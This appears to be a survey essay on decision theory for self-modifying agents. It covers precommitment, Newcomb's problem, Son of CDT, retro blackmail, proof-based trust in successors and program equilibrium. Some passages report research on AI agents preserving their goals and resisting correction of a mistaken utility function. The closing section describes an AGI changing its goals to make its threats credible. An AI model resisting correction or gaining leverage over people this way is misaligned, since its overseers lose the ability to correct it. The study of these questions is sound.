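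The commenter who defends precommitment answers that people do change their strategies. Someone may face a situation before committing to the strategy they are considering, fail to follow it, and then commit to it five minutes later. The two commenters eventually agree that they have been talking about different things. If an agent adopts a strategy at half past ten, it was always going to be running that strategy at eleven, and nothing it did could change that. But it still ran a different algorithm at ten.

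In Newcomb's problem, the program's code on Sunday, together with what it will learn on Monday, determines both Monday's rewrite and what the successor will do on Tuesday night. This weakens the objection that the outcome is still open because the successor can undo the rewrite on Tuesday. The successor may be allowed to edit its code even though that code guarantees it never will.

The rewrite can be fully predictable and still make a difference, as the predictor's own move does when it fills the box. Without Monday's edit, the agent would still be running CDT on Wednesday and would take both boxes. So the claim that there is no separate act of committing is wrong for an agent that starts with CDT and has to change. The claim is more plausible for an agent whose designer gave it UDT from the start, because that agent will take one box without ever committing itself to anything.

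Another commenter says that an agent can get everything precommitment offers by doing what it wishes it had committed to, and calls this "free precommitment". This is close to the view that a good decision rule needs no commitment power. Both sides also agree that a specific commitment, such as "take one box on Wednesday", has to be in place before the situation arises. The timing doesn't matter for a commitment that covers every situation the agent might face, because it is indistinguishable from a strategy the agent has had all along.

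### A model in which each act names the next policy

Everitt and colleagues give a more exact model of an agent that can always edit itself again. At each step, the agent chooses both an act in the world and the name of the policy that will make the next choice. The agent then receives a percept, which is whatever it observes, and the newly named policy takes over. Names can be the texts of computer programs. The model uses names because there are more possible policies than programs, so some policies have no name and no agent can switch to them.

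An agent that keeps its code unchanged chooses a policy that outputs itself as the next policy at every step. The automaton corresponds to a policy that outputs "wait, and keep this policy" on Tuesday and "take one box, and keep this policy" on Wednesday. The plan-storing wrapper corresponds to one that outputs "wait, and switch to a policy that takes both boxes" on Tuesday night. In this model, the policy chosen on Monday determines both what happens to the code on Tuesday and which boxes the agent takes on Wednesday, so the agent has no separate power to revoke it.

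The model was built for a different purpose. In 2008, Stephen Omohundro argued that any sufficiently intelligent system will try to preserve its goals, because a goal is more likely to be achieved if later versions of the system pursue it too. Everitt and colleagues wanted to know when this is true. Their answer depends on how the agent values the pair *a* that it chooses after a history *h*:

Q(h, a) = E[ u(h′) + γ · V(h′, π′) ]

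Here *h′* is the history after the next percept, *u* gives the utility of that step, *π′* is the policy that *a* names, and *V* is the value of everything that happens once *π′* takes over. The discount factor *γ*, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later steps, and E is the average over possible percepts. The utility of each step lies between 0 and 1, so the total can't exceed 1/(1 − *γ*), which is 10 when *γ* is 0.9.

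Agents that use this formula with their current utility function are "realistic". Everitt and colleagues compare them with two others:

- A hedonistic agent uses the utility function it will have after the change. It does best by adopting a function that gives every outcome a utility of 1, as the chess player does, and it can then expect the maximum total whatever happens on the board.
- An ignorant agent uses its current utility function but calculates as though its current policy would go on making the choices. It sees no difference between a harmless edit and a disastrous one, so it may damage itself by accident.

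Realistic agents keep their goals. If the first policy is optimal, every later policy the agent switches to will do as well, judged by the original utility function, as the first policy would have. Such an agent may still edit itself, for example to run faster, but the edits won't make it worse at pursuing its original goal. This guarantee covers only the histories the agent reaches, so a later policy might behave badly in a situation that never comes up.

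Everitt and colleagues note that a realistic agent will resist attempts to correct a mistaken utility function. If its designers have made it explore unfamiliar options even when doing so lowers expected utility, it may edit itself to stop exploring.

The result might seem to imply that a rational agent never has reason to become a one-boxer. By the original program's own goal, taking one box on Wednesday is $1,000 worse than taking both, so it would take both. If realistic agents only switch to policies that do as well as the original, the program shouldn't make Monday's edit.

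But the proof assumes modification-independence, which means that the probability the agent assigns to each percept depends on what it has done and observed in the world, not on how it has modified itself. The utility function must also ignore modifications. Everitt and colleagues call the condition on beliefs "mainly a technical assumption" and consider it reasonable if the agent's internals are shielded enough from its environment.

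A predictor that reads code violates modification-independence. In two possible histories, the program does nothing on Monday except wait, but it keeps CDT in one and switches to the automaton in the other. Its acts in the world are the same in both, so under modification-independence the probability *q* that the opaque box is full must be the same. Keeping CDT is then worth *q* × $1,000,000 + $1,000 and switching is worth *q* × $1,000,000, so the program should keep CDT, as the theorem implies. If the predictor reads the code, however, *q* is 1 per cent in the first history and 99 per cent in the second, and switching is better by $979,000.

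Without the assumption, the theorem's conclusion can fail too. A realistic agent that expects its code to be read will choose the automaton on Monday, even though on Wednesday the automaton does $1,000 worse by the original goal than the original policy would from that point. The result therefore doesn't settle Newcomb's problem. It does explain why a realistic agent has no use for commitment power in an ordinary environment, where nobody reads its code. In that environment, the agent never has a reason to prefer a successor that chooses differently.

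### Agents that optimize imperfectly

Everitt and colleagues also assume that the agent always finds the best option. Tětek and colleagues keep the rest of the model, including modification-independence, but consider agents with four kinds of slight imperfection: choosing suboptimal acts, having the wrong utility function, having wrong beliefs about the environment, and discounting the future at the wrong rate.

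With the last three, the ability to self-modify does no extra damage. The agent is wrong about something, but it optimizes perfectly by its own standards, so it doesn't make edits it would regard as worse. For example, if its utility function is off by at most 0.01 at each step and *γ* is 0.9, it can lose up to about 0.2 out of a possible 10, and this limit doesn't rise over time.

An agent that chooses slightly suboptimal acts can do much worse. If each choice may fall short of the best by *ε*, the loss at step *t* can be as large as

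min( ε / γᵗ⁻¹, 1/(1 − γ) )

The first term grows exponentially, and the second is the most there is to lose. With *ε* at 0.01 and *γ* at 0.9, the limits are as follows. (They are exact only up to a constant factor, so the growth matters more than the particular figures.)

| Step | Largest possible loss from that step on, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.026 |
| 50 | 1.75 |
| 67 and later | 10 |

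This happens because the agent discounts future losses. At the first step, a loss of 9.4 that begins at step 66 counts for only 0.01, because the agent multiplies it by 0.9 sixty-five times. An agent that tolerates errors of 0.01 may therefore accept an edit that will make its distant successor perform very badly. An agent that can't edit itself may make a small mistake at step 66, but its policy won't have changed by then.

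These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every such agent will deteriorate this far. Still, a UDT successor keeps its code because it judges that restoring CDT would be a mistake, and imperfect optimizers make mistakes. The risk may be negligible over two days, but for a commitment that has to last for years, removing the ability to edit would be safer than relying on the successor never to use it badly.

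The analysis also assumes that no human operator can correct the agent. In practice, an owner with a backup could reverse the damage after noticing it. But the owner could also use the backup to undo a commitment, so an owner who wants to be able to repair the program can't guarantee to the predictor that nobody will restore the old version.

### Proving that a successor reasons soundly

All of this assumes that the program can predict on Monday what its successor will do. If an agent requires proof of its successor's behavior, the Löbian obstacle can prevent it from making that prediction.

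Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, gives the example of a machine that may perform some action only after it has verified a sentence, *A*. The machine reasons in a formal system *S*, a set of axioms and rules that includes ordinary arithmetic. To save time, it builds an assistant that also reasons in *S* to look for a proof of *A*. The assistant reports that it has found one.

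The machine now knows that *A* is provable in *S*. To conclude that *A* is true, it needs the principle "if *A* is provable in *S*, then *A*". By Löb's theorem, *S* can prove this principle only for sentences that it can already prove. So the machine can't act on the report. It has to get the full proof from the assistant and check every line, even though it already knows how the check will turn out. The same problem arises within a single machine. It may be able to prove that *A* is provable, but be unable to act because the proof of *A* would be astronomically long.

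A successor takes over completely from the agent that created it. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* uses "tiling" to mean that an agent creates similar or slightly better versions of itself, which then do the same. An agent like Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which Everitt and colleagues describe as rewriting its code only after proving that the rewrite is beneficial, would face an obstacle in trusting its successor. If the successor will also act on proofs, the original would like to rely on those proofs without having seen them.

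Weaver notes that letting the machine act on "*A* is provable in *S*" just as it would on *A* itself easily fixes the assistant's case. A harder case involves infinitely many sentences. The machine may prove that, for every number *n*, it can prove that some condition holds for *n*, and still be unable to prove that the condition holds for all numbers. No consistent system of this kind can avoid this gap, which could matter for a permanent rewrite. The original might prove that, for each future day, it can prove that the successor won't change its code that day, and still be unable to prove that the successor will never change it.

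Weaver proposes adding a notion of "assertibility", which applies to a sentence when there is a perfect rational justification for it. The enlarged system can prove that all its own theorems are assertible. It avoids the obstacle because it has no general principle for inferring *A* from "*A* is assertible". The system is consistent as long as the axioms of *S* are true. A machine permitted to act on assertible sentences could then rely on its assistant, but only because its designer had decided that assertibility was good enough.

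Many agents don't need proof. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with noticing that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason probabilistically. The business program, which reasons this way, rewrites itself on Monday because it expects $979,000 more if it does. A small chance that its successor will restore the old code only lowers that figure.

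## Predictions made before the rewrite

Even if nobody restores the old code and the successor does on Wednesday exactly what the program intended on Monday, the program still has to decide what behaviour to write into its successor. If it uses causal decision theory (CDT), it compares what each possible rewrite would cause from Monday onwards. No rewrite can change a forecast made on Sunday, so that forecast gives the program no reason to prefer one rewrite to another.

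Soares and Fallenstein write in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2014) that a CDT agent that can rewrite itself at time *t* will arrange to do, from then on, whatever would have been best according to a causal calculation made at *t*. Arbital calls the resulting agent Son of CDT. It does well on forecasting problems that begin after *t*, but no better than ordinary CDT on those that began earlier.

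Suppose someone is about to copy a CDT agent and have the two play a prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Under CDT, the agent should rewrite itself as a cooperator before the copying, because the copy will then be a cooperator too and the agent will get 2 instead of 1. If its first chance to rewrite itself comes after the copying, the agent still wants the same thing, but it should leave its code alone because editing its own program no longer changes the copy's. The copy reasons in the same way, so both defect and get 1.

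### One rewrite and two predictors

Suppose the business program will play two games on Wednesday, each with its own predictor and pair of boxes. The first predictor read the code on Sunday and filled its boxes that night. The second will read the code on Tuesday. Both are right 99 times in 100. The first can be this accurate despite Monday's rewrite because it can work out from Sunday's code how the program will rewrite itself when it is told about the boxes.

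Let *q* be the probability the program assigns on Monday to the first predictor's opaque box being full. The last column below gives the average payoff of programs whose Sunday code leads to each kind of successor.

| What the successor does | Value according to CDT on Monday | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Takes one box in both games | *q* × $1,000,000 + $990,000 | $1,980,000 |
| Takes both boxes in the first game and one in the second | *q* × $1,000,000 + $991,000 | $1,001,000 |
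| Takes one box in the first game and both in the second | *q* × $1,000,000 + $11,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Takes both boxes in both games | *q* × $1,000,000 + $12,000 | $22,000 |

CDT ranks the second row highest whatever *q* is. That row is worth $1,000 more than the first because it includes the contents of the first predictor's transparent box. Son of CDT therefore takes both boxes in the first game and one box in the second. The first predictor usually predicts this and leaves its opaque box empty, so Son of CDT averages $979,000 less than a program that takes one box in both games.

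The comments on *Can you control the past*, an essay on decision theory, include a similar case about people. One reader imagines two firm believers in CDT, Alice and Bob, who realise while talking that they could commit to one-boxing right away, in case they ever meet such a predictor. Another reader replies that they would then take one box only if the predictor had studied them after their conversation. If it had studied them earlier, they would still take both, even if it could foresee how the conversation would end. This reader concludes that a CDT agent has no real way to fix itself.

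The version of the code a predictor examines matters more than the date of its forecast. Suppose an agent rewrites itself on Monday, and a predictor fills its boxes on Tuesday using a backup of the agent's code from Sunday. The forecast comes after the rewrite, but the rewrite can't affect it because the backup contains only the old code. Son of CDT would therefore take both boxes from this predictor too.

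### The blackmailer who has the original code

Soares and Fallenstein use blackmail to show how expensive this can be. In their basic case, an artificial agent has grown rich on the stock market. A researcher known for honesty acquires its source code and can use it to predict the agent's actions perfectly. The researcher also has a virus that would crash the market, costing the agent and the researcher at least $150 million each. Once released, the virus stays inactive for a day, and the agent can stop it only by wiring the researcher $100 million. The researcher is very averse to risk and will release the virus only if quite sure that the agent will pay.

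Once the virus is out, a CDT agent pays, because losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. The researcher foresees this, releases the virus and collects the money. An agent that would refuse to pay would never face the virus. Unlike the baron who threatened the countess, the researcher doesn't need commitment power to make the threat work, because the virus will activate without any further decision.

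A CDT agent can protect itself if it can rewrite its code before the researcher takes it. The agent rewrites itself to refuse blackmail, and the researcher reads the new code and does not release the virus. CDT recommends paying for this chance, up to $100 million if the agent would otherwise certainly be blackmailed.

In the second version, which Soares and Fallenstein call retro blackmail, the researcher has the agent's original source code. The agent can rewrite itself after the researcher gets this code but before the researcher decides whether to release the virus. The researcher knows about this opportunity and accounts for it when predicting what the agent will do.

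The agent still seems able to influence the researcher's decision by rewriting itself, since the researcher hasn't decided yet. But the researcher decides by working out what the original code would do, including whether it would rewrite itself. The table shows what the agent loses for each combination of what it does and what the researcher predicts it will do.

| | Forecast agent rewrites itself to refuse | Forecast agent keeps its code |
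|---|---|---|
| Real agent rewrites itself to refuse | Nothing | $150 million |
| Real agent keeps its code | Nothing | $100 million |

The real agent's choice doesn't cause the forecast agent's choice, so CDT treats the column as fixed. In the left-hand column there is no virus, so rewriting makes no difference. In the right-hand column the virus arrives anyway, and an agent that has rewritten itself to refuse loses $50 million more than one that pays. Because rewriting can only hurt the agent, CDT recommends against it. The forecast agent reaches the same conclusion, so the researcher releases the virus and the real agent pays $100 million.

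According to Soares and Fallenstein, a CDT agent that was certain of the right-hand column would even pay $49 million to prevent the rewrite, because it would then lose $149 million in total instead of the $150 million it expects to lose if the rewrite goes ahead. On its first day, the agent would also decline a general rewrite against any future blackmailer who has the original code, because it would face the same table.

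Soares and Fallenstein want a decision theory that supports different reasoning. The forecast agent has the same code and faces the same question, so it will give the same answer. That leaves only the top left and bottom right cells, and the agent should rewrite itself because losing nothing is better than losing $100 million.

An agent gets this result only if it chooses whole policies and lets the forecast vary with the policy, as UDT does. An agent that scores whole policies by their causal effects will refuse in the basic case but still pay in retro blackmail. Soares and Fallenstein acknowledge that nobody had a fully satisfactory formal account of this kind of reasoning when they wrote.

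A CDT agent may have reason to rewrite itself if the researcher forecasts by running the original code in a convincing simulation, because the agent then can't tell whether it is the real one. Suppose it thinks it is equally likely to be real or simulated, and cares only about the real account. If it is the simulated agent, rewriting itself causes the researcher to hold back the virus, which saves at least $100 million. If it is the real agent, rewriting costs at most $50 million. CDT then recommends the rewrite, as it would for any chance of being simulated above one in three. This argument doesn't apply if the researcher reasons about the code without running it, for example by proving theorems about its output.

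### Predictors that act before the agent exists

Meacham considers a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor makes her prediction before the agent is born. A causal agent that can bind itself can't do so early enough to influence the prediction, so it takes both boxes and, with a nearly perfect predictor, usually gets $1,000.

Meacham uses this case against people who accept the Binding Principle, which excuses a bad result if only agents that can't bind themselves suffer it. The principle helps EDT more than CDT. An evidential agent that can bind itself will commit to taking one transparent box before it sees inside, and to betting on the Yankees before the predictor tells it whether it will win. The principle therefore excuses these losses for EDT. It doesn't excuse CDT's loss to the predictor that makes its prediction before the agent's birth, because a causal agent loses there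 even if it can bind itself. Defenders of CDT who accept the principle can still say that the predictor rewards irrationality, but they can no longer answer that evidential agents have similar problems.

*notes on can you control the past* disputes the idea that an agent's decision can matter only once the agent exists. It distinguishes the whole agent, with its memories and experiences, from its decision algorithm, which is a much smaller part and exists in many more places. If a predictor reasons accurately about what the algorithm will output, then in the relevant sense the algorithm is already running in the predictor's reasoning, perhaps long before the agent is born. A defender of CDT can accept this and still deny that the newborn agent causes anything in the predictor's past.

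Benja Fallenstein has considered a harder case, based on counterfactual mugging, in which a coin decides whether the agent exists at all. A version for the business program might begin with the predictor tossing a fair coin before anyone has run the program. The coin lands tails, so the owner runs the program, and the predictor asks it for $100. If the coin had landed heads, nobody would ever have run the program, but the predictor would have studied its code and given the owner $10,000 if the code implied that the program would pay after tails.

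In the ordinary version, a CDT agent that hears about the game a day early will rewrite itself so that it pays. In this version, the coin had already landed tails when the program first ran, so no rewrite could ever have caused the owner to get the $10,000. Son of CDT therefore refuses to pay. UDT pays if its prior gives heads and tails equal weight, since the policy of paying then has an expected value of $4,950. But the prior must not include the fact that the program is running, because that fact rules out heads.

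Fallenstein argued in 2010 that an agent should refuse in a similar case, where the coin was tossed a million years ago and the predictor would have made the sky green if it had landed the other way. Everyone has always seen a blue sky, so nobody has ever had an incentive to become the type of agent that pays. Fallenstein later concluded that the agent should pay, partly because a predictor can reason about an agent that never exists. If that agent's code includes the step "I exist, so the coin must have landed tails", the predictor will find that step and the refusal that follows from it. The reasoning is sound whenever somebody carries it out, but code that contains it still loses its owner $10,000 if the coin lands heads.

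Fallenstein's other reason is that agents can make absurd choices when they update on evidence that depends on their own decisions. Suppose a predictor wakes an agent in 2100 and may offer it a button that does nothing except harm the agent. The predictor offers the button only if humanity has flourished and it expects the agent to press, or if humanity has died out and it expects the agent not to press. An agent that updates on the offer and treats its choice as evidence will press, because pressing is almost conclusive evidence that humanity has flourished. But pressing only harms the agent, since humanity's fate is already settled. A causal agent would not press, so this example is a problem for EDT and gives a defender of CDT no reason to pay the $100.

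### Paying for what can no longer be changed

Defenders of CDT can reply that nobody should give up money for an outcome they can no longer change. By Monday the first predictor's opaque box is already full or empty, and a successor that gives up $1,000 in that game gets nothing for it. On this view, Son of CDT isn't arbitrary in treating the two predictors differently. The program rewrites itself only for the second predictor because the rewrite can affect only that predictor's prediction.

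This reply is convincing if one already thinks that acts should be judged by their effects. Schwarz explains in a review of functional decision theory that the theory's supporters instead judge a pattern of behaviour by how good it is for the agent. By that standard, the program's average loss of $979,000 counts against Son of CDT, no matter how early the first predictor made its forecast.

Retro blackmail is a harder case for the reply, because the researcher has not yet decided. The fixed fact is what the agent's original code implies, and the agent is running that code while it deliberates. Critics of CDT say it compares outcomes that can't happen, since the real agent and the forecast agent can't choose differently.

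But a commenter on *can you control the past* points out a difficulty with this criticism, using two identical deterministic programs that have both defected. One can't cooperate while the other defects, but given their code, they can't both cooperate either. Any statement about what would have happened if one had cooperated therefore starts from a contradiction, and anything follows from a contradiction. So the impossibility of two cells in the retro blackmail table isn't enough to show that the agent should compare the other two. Critics of CDT also have to explain why their own impossible alternative is the right one to consider.

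The mathematician Scott Garrabrant complains that "son of" theories are opaque and unmotivated. He calls them opaque because we can't find out what Son of CDT will do without working out what CDT would turn into and then reasoning about that new agent, which we probably understand much less well. He calls them unmotivated because the philosophical arguments for CDT aren't arguments for its successor, and if people had good reasons to like Son of CDT, they would probably have given it its own name.

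Son of CDT is only as well supported as CDT itself. Anyone who trusts CDT's decisions should also trust its decision to replace itself. But someone who already rejects CDT because it takes both boxes has no reason to accept a successor that still does so whenever the forecast was based on the old code.

Garrabrant still sees some use in the idea. An agent with little computing power might choose which program it wants to run once it has more, without knowing what its later calculations will reveal. He argues that this makes the later agent both a "son" of the earlier one and an updateless agent. If he is right, a practical version of UDT may have a similar limit, because it can consider only possibilities it hadn't ruled out when it chose its policy.

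### How often the limit matters

The limit rarely matters for people. Few forecasters, if any, have predicted anyone in enough detail to say how that person would later decide to change. Most rely on reputation and past behaviour, so someone who changes early enough can often influence later forecasts.

A program is especially exposed to predictions based on its original code, because its developers may store that code, back it up and run copies of it on many machines. Soares and Fallenstein observe that anyone with access to the original code can put the agent into a decision problem that began in its past. A blackmailer might do this years after the rewrite, so the agent remains exposed even if it has dealt with every prediction that existed when it rewrote itself.

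The forecaster doesn't have to be perfect either. Soares and Fallenstein imagine programmers who know an agent's inner workings well enough to predict with 90 per cent accuracy whether it will cooperate with them. In the blackmail cases, the researcher gains $100 million if the agent pays and loses $150 million if it refuses. A researcher who didn't mind risk would release the virus if the chance of payment was above 60 per cent, but the researcher in the example wants to be much surer.

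The original code may be less useful for predicting a program that learns, since its later behaviour also depends on its training and experience. A forecaster would also need a record of these, or confidence that they don't affect the choice in question. An owner could also reduce the danger by deleting old copies, but only those they know about and control.

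## Whether others can see and trust the rewrite

Even if the business program rewrites itself in time and nobody reverses the rewrite, the program gains nothing if the predictor never finds out. A commitment meant to influence someone else has to settle what the agent will do, and the other party has to know that it is settled.

McClennen's game between Row and Column shows what happens when the second part is missing. Row again moves first, and its payoff is listed first in each pair.

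| | Column cooperates | Column exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Row trusts | 4, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Row does not trust | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Without commitment, each player gets 2. Suppose Column edits its code so that it will cooperate, but Row doesn't believe it. Row then withholds its trust, Column cooperates anyway, and Column gets 1. Yudkowsky points out that this is Column's worst possible result, and that a purely mental resolution might well lead to it.

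Row can reasonably trust Column without being certain that Column has bound itself. Suppose Column will exploit Row unless it is bound, and let *r* be the probability Row assigns to its being bound. The expected value to Row of trusting is 4*r* + (1 − *r*), or 1 + 3*r*, and that of not trusting is 3*r* + 2(1 − *r*), or 2 + *r*. Row should therefore trust Column if *r* is above one half. Column gains 1 by binding itself if Row then trusts it and loses 1 if Row doesn't, so it should bind itself only if Row is more likely than not to trust it.

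If Column instead binds itself to cooperate only if Row trusts it, Row gets only 2 by not trusting it, so Row should trust Column whenever *r* is above one third. But Column still gains nothing unless Row believes the commitment.

Ulysses doesn't have this difficulty, because his ropes work whether or not the Sirens know about them. Newcomb's problem avoids it by stipulating that the predictor is reliable. McClennen doesn't assume that Row is a reliable predictor, so Column may have to take some outward step that Row can check. Yudkowsky compares Column's position to international diplomacy.

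If we drop the stipulation, Monday's edit can still be worthwhile under Newcomb's payoffs, even if the predictor is unlikely to notice it. Suppose the predictor notices the edit with probability *s* and otherwise expects two-boxing. The expected payoff is then *s* × $1,000,000 with the edit and $1,000 without it, so the edit is worthwhile if *s* is above 1 in 1,000.

### Programs that read each other

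One way to give both parties the knowledge they need is to let their programs read each other. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, builds on John von Neumann's observation that a computer program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. In his set-up, each player submits a program to a computer, which runs them all. Each program can read the others before it chooses an action.

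The programs form a program equilibrium if no player could do better by submitting a different program while the others keep theirs. This is Nash equilibrium applied to the choice of programs instead of actions.

Tennenholtz's main example is a prisoner's dilemma played once. Two programmers each decide whether to open their disk space to public use. With the same payoffs as in the game between copies (2 each for cooperating, 1 each for defecting, and 3 against 0 if only one defects), two programmers who choose acts directly both defect and get 1. Now suppose both submit this program:

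```
if the other program's text = my text:
    cooperate
otherwise:
    defect
```

The texts match, so both programs cooperate and each player gets 2. If one player submits anything else, the texts don't match and the other program defects. That player then gets at most 1, so neither player has a reason to deviate.

Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, so reading code makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. Tennenholtz proves that programs in equilibrium can produce any feasible result that gives each player at least the lowest payoff the others can hold it to, which is 1 in this game. Some of these results are unequal. For example, the programs could have the first player always cooperate and the second cooperate 60 per cent of the time, for average payoffs of 1.2 and 2.4. The first player accepts this because any other program would bring it at most 1.

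Comparing source code is a crude way for programs to decide whom to trust. According to *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), two programs that do this will defect against each other if one is written in C++ and the other in Python. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024), Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer call Tennenholtz's equilibria "very brittle" and study programs that run the other player's program instead. These programs treat two opponents alike if they act alike, but without a shared source of random numbers, they can't support every result that Tennenholtz's programs can.

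Another approach is to look for a proof. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) discusses a program called DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". It cooperates if it finds a proof, up to some maximum length, that the other program will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. As long as its proof system proves only true statements, no other program can exploit it.

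Andrew Critch and colleagues showed in 2022 that two copies of DupocBot cooperate if the maximum proof length is large enough, even though each is waiting for a proof about the other. This follows from a version of Löb's theorem, the result that makes it hard for an agent relying on proof to trust its successor. Anyone who reads the code can prove that if a short enough proof of cooperation exists, the two copies will cooperate. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove a conditional of this form can also prove that they cooperate. The version for proofs of limited length lets the programs find such a proof before they give up.

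### Changing the program after the other player has read it

Halperin objects that program equilibrium assumes commitment power, which players would lose if they could rewrite their programs after the programs had read each other. The prisoner's dilemma above can test this objection. Both players submit the matching program. Each program compares the texts, finds that they match and prepares to cooperate. Before the programs act, each player can replace its program with one that always defects. The table shows one player's payoffs at that point.

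| | Other player keeps its program | Other player switches |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the matching program | 2 | 0 |
| Switch to "always defect" | 3 | 1 |

This is the original prisoner's dilemma again. Switching is better whatever the other player does, so both switch and each gets a payoff of 1. Each can foresee this when it submits its program, so neither learns anything useful from the matching texts about what the other will do.

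The result depends on when the last reading happens. If the computer compares the texts again after the last edit, a player who switches causes a mismatch and gets at most 1. Players can therefore edit their programs for as long as they like, provided that the version the other side reads is the version that runs.

Who makes the edit also matters. Halperin's players are outside their programs, as Tennenholtz's programmers are, and nothing in the submitted text determines what they do next. A self-modifying program has no separate player behind it, except perhaps its owner. A capable reader who sees all of its code, including the code that decides on edits, can tell whether the program will switch after being read. The matching program has no code for editing itself, so it won't switch unless someone replaces it. Halperin is right that program equilibrium assumes commitment power, but a reader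 can check at least part of that assumption if the program's text is complete and readable.

Halperin accepts that the concept may suit some cases, such as dealings between decentralised autonomous organisations, which run on rules written in software. Duclaux and colleagues later state the assumption openly, describing programs as "mutually transparent commitment devices" and counting company bylaws and government constitutions among them.

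### Contracts that refer to one another

Economists have studied a similar arrangement with contracts in place of programs. Peters and Szentes (2009) state in the first sentence of *Definable and Contractible Contracts* that their players can commit themselves. The players do so by writing contracts whose terms depend on the other players' contracts.

One of their examples is a tax treaty. People who work in Pennsylvania but live in another state are exempt from Pennsylvania's tax if their home state has a "reciprocal" agreement. Suppose state A wants to exempt residents of state B in return for the same treatment. If B's law exempted A's residents unconditionally, A would have no reason to exempt B's. So B's law must also be reciprocal, but the definition of a reciprocal law is circular, because it is a law that exempts residents of states with reciprocal laws.

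Contracts that react to the other side's *acts* can fail to determine a single outcome. Suppose each of two firms promises to charge a high price if the other does, and otherwise to sell at cost. The contracts are satisfied if both firms charge the high price, but also if both sell at cost. If each firm instead promises to charge less than the other, no pair of prices satisfies both contracts.

Peters and Szentes avoid this by making each contract depend on the other contract's *text*. They give every possible text its own number, called a Gödel code, and a contract is a rule that assigns an act to each number the other contract might have. Any two contracts then determine exactly one pair of acts.

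A contract that cooperates only with copies of itself can't simply include its own number, because inserting the number changes the text and therefore the number. Peters and Szentes solve this with a template containing a blank:

"Cooperate if the other contract is the text you get by taking text number __ and writing that number in its blank. Otherwise defect."

The template has a number too, say 5,000. Writing 5,000 in the blank produces a contract that cooperates with whatever text results from taking text 5,000 and writing 5,000 in its blank. That text is the contract itself. Two players who sign it cooperate, and anyone who signs something else faces defection, as with Tennenholtz's matching program.

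When all players know one another's circumstances, such contracts can support a wide range of cooperative outcomes. In *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, DiGiovanni and Clifton likewise write that earlier work on transparent computer agents resolved failures of cooperation in this setting. Peters and Szentes find that when players have private information, contracts generally achieve less than a central authority could by designing the rules for everyone.

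### When the reading may be wrong

In the cases so far, each side has read the other's code or contract correctly. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, finds that even slight noise in the second player's view of the first player's commitment eliminates the advantage of committing first.

Suppose that in McClennen's game, Column installs either a program that cooperates or one that exploits. Row then reads the program, but misreads it 1 time in 100.

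Suppose Row is sure that Column will install the cooperating program. Row will then dismiss a reading of "exploits" as an error and trust Column anyway, so Column can install the exploiting program and get 4 instead of 3. If Row is instead sure that Column will install the exploiting program, it will dismiss a reading of "cooperates" as an error and never trust Column. Column would then get only 1 by cooperating, so it exploits. Only the second expectation is stable, and under it each player gets 2, the same as if Row couldn't read the code.

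This argument assumes that Column picks one program or the other without randomising. van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, reply that Bagwell's claim depends on excluding random choices. If players may randomise, his game always has another equilibrium, which is close to the first player's result under perfect observation when there is little noise. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, notes that Bagwell was aware of this equilibrium.

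In McClennen's game, Column would install the cooperating program 99 times in 100. A reading of "exploits" is then equally likely to be a mistake about a cooperating program (99 per cent × 1 per cent) or a correct reading of an exploiting one (1 per cent × 99 per cent). After such a reading, Row is therefore indifferent between trusting Column and not, and trusts it about 49 per cent of the time. After a reading of "cooperates", Row always trusts Column. Column averages about 2.99 with either program, so it has no reason to change how often it installs each.

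| How often Row misreads the code | How often Column cooperates | How often Row trusts Column after reading "exploits" | Column's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 49% | 2.99 |
| 5% | 95% | 44% | 2.94 |
| 10% | 90% | 38% | 2.88 |
| 20% | 80% | 17% | 2.67 |

The reply shows that noise does not necessarily destroy the value of commitment, but the equilibrium in which each player gets 2 remains possible. The better equilibrium is also an odd one for a designer to aim for, because it requires Column to exploit Row occasionally. Otherwise Row would have no reason to pay attention to what it reads.

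In *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996) find that in almost all finite games with this structure, at least one outcome of the game without noise approximately survives when the noise is small. *Commitment and Observability in an Economic Environment* describes a class of games where this fails. In these games, the value of a commitment depends on prices that other agents choose from a continuous range.

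Reading code also takes effort. According to *The Fragility of Commitment*, if observing the first player's act takes even a little effort, both players in many standard games get the payoffs they would get if nobody could observe it. The logic is similar to Bagwell's. If Row is sure what Column has installed, Row gains nothing by looking, and if Row won't look, Column may as well exploit that. Commitment regains its value if the players are less than fully rational and sometimes make mistakes.

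The predictor in Newcomb's problem can also be wrong 1 time in 100, but the program still gains $979,000 by rewriting itself. This works because the predictor always acts on its forecast, whereas Row may decide that its reading is wrong. If Row always acted on its reading, Column would average 2.98 by cooperating and 2.02 by exploiting, so it would cooperate every time. Row would then average 3.99 instead of 2. Row would therefore also benefit from commitment power, because it could bind itself to act on its readings.

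### Changing one's goals in order to gain trust

An agent that can rewrite itself may have reason to change its goals as well as its actions. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) argue in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* that an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI with abilities as broad as a person's, might change its goals to make its promises and threats believable.

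In one example, Alice can play Nice or Mean, and an AGI promises to reward her for playing Nice. Once she has done so, the AGI has nothing to gain by rewarding her, so Alice, foreseeing this, plays Mean. Suppose the AGI gains 10 utility if she plays Nice and loses 3 by rewarding her. If it visibly changes its utility function so that it would lose 5 by breaking the promise, it will reward her, and Alice can safely play Nice. The AGI then ends up with 7 by its original utility function instead of 0. The same kind of change would work for a threat to punish her for playing Mean.

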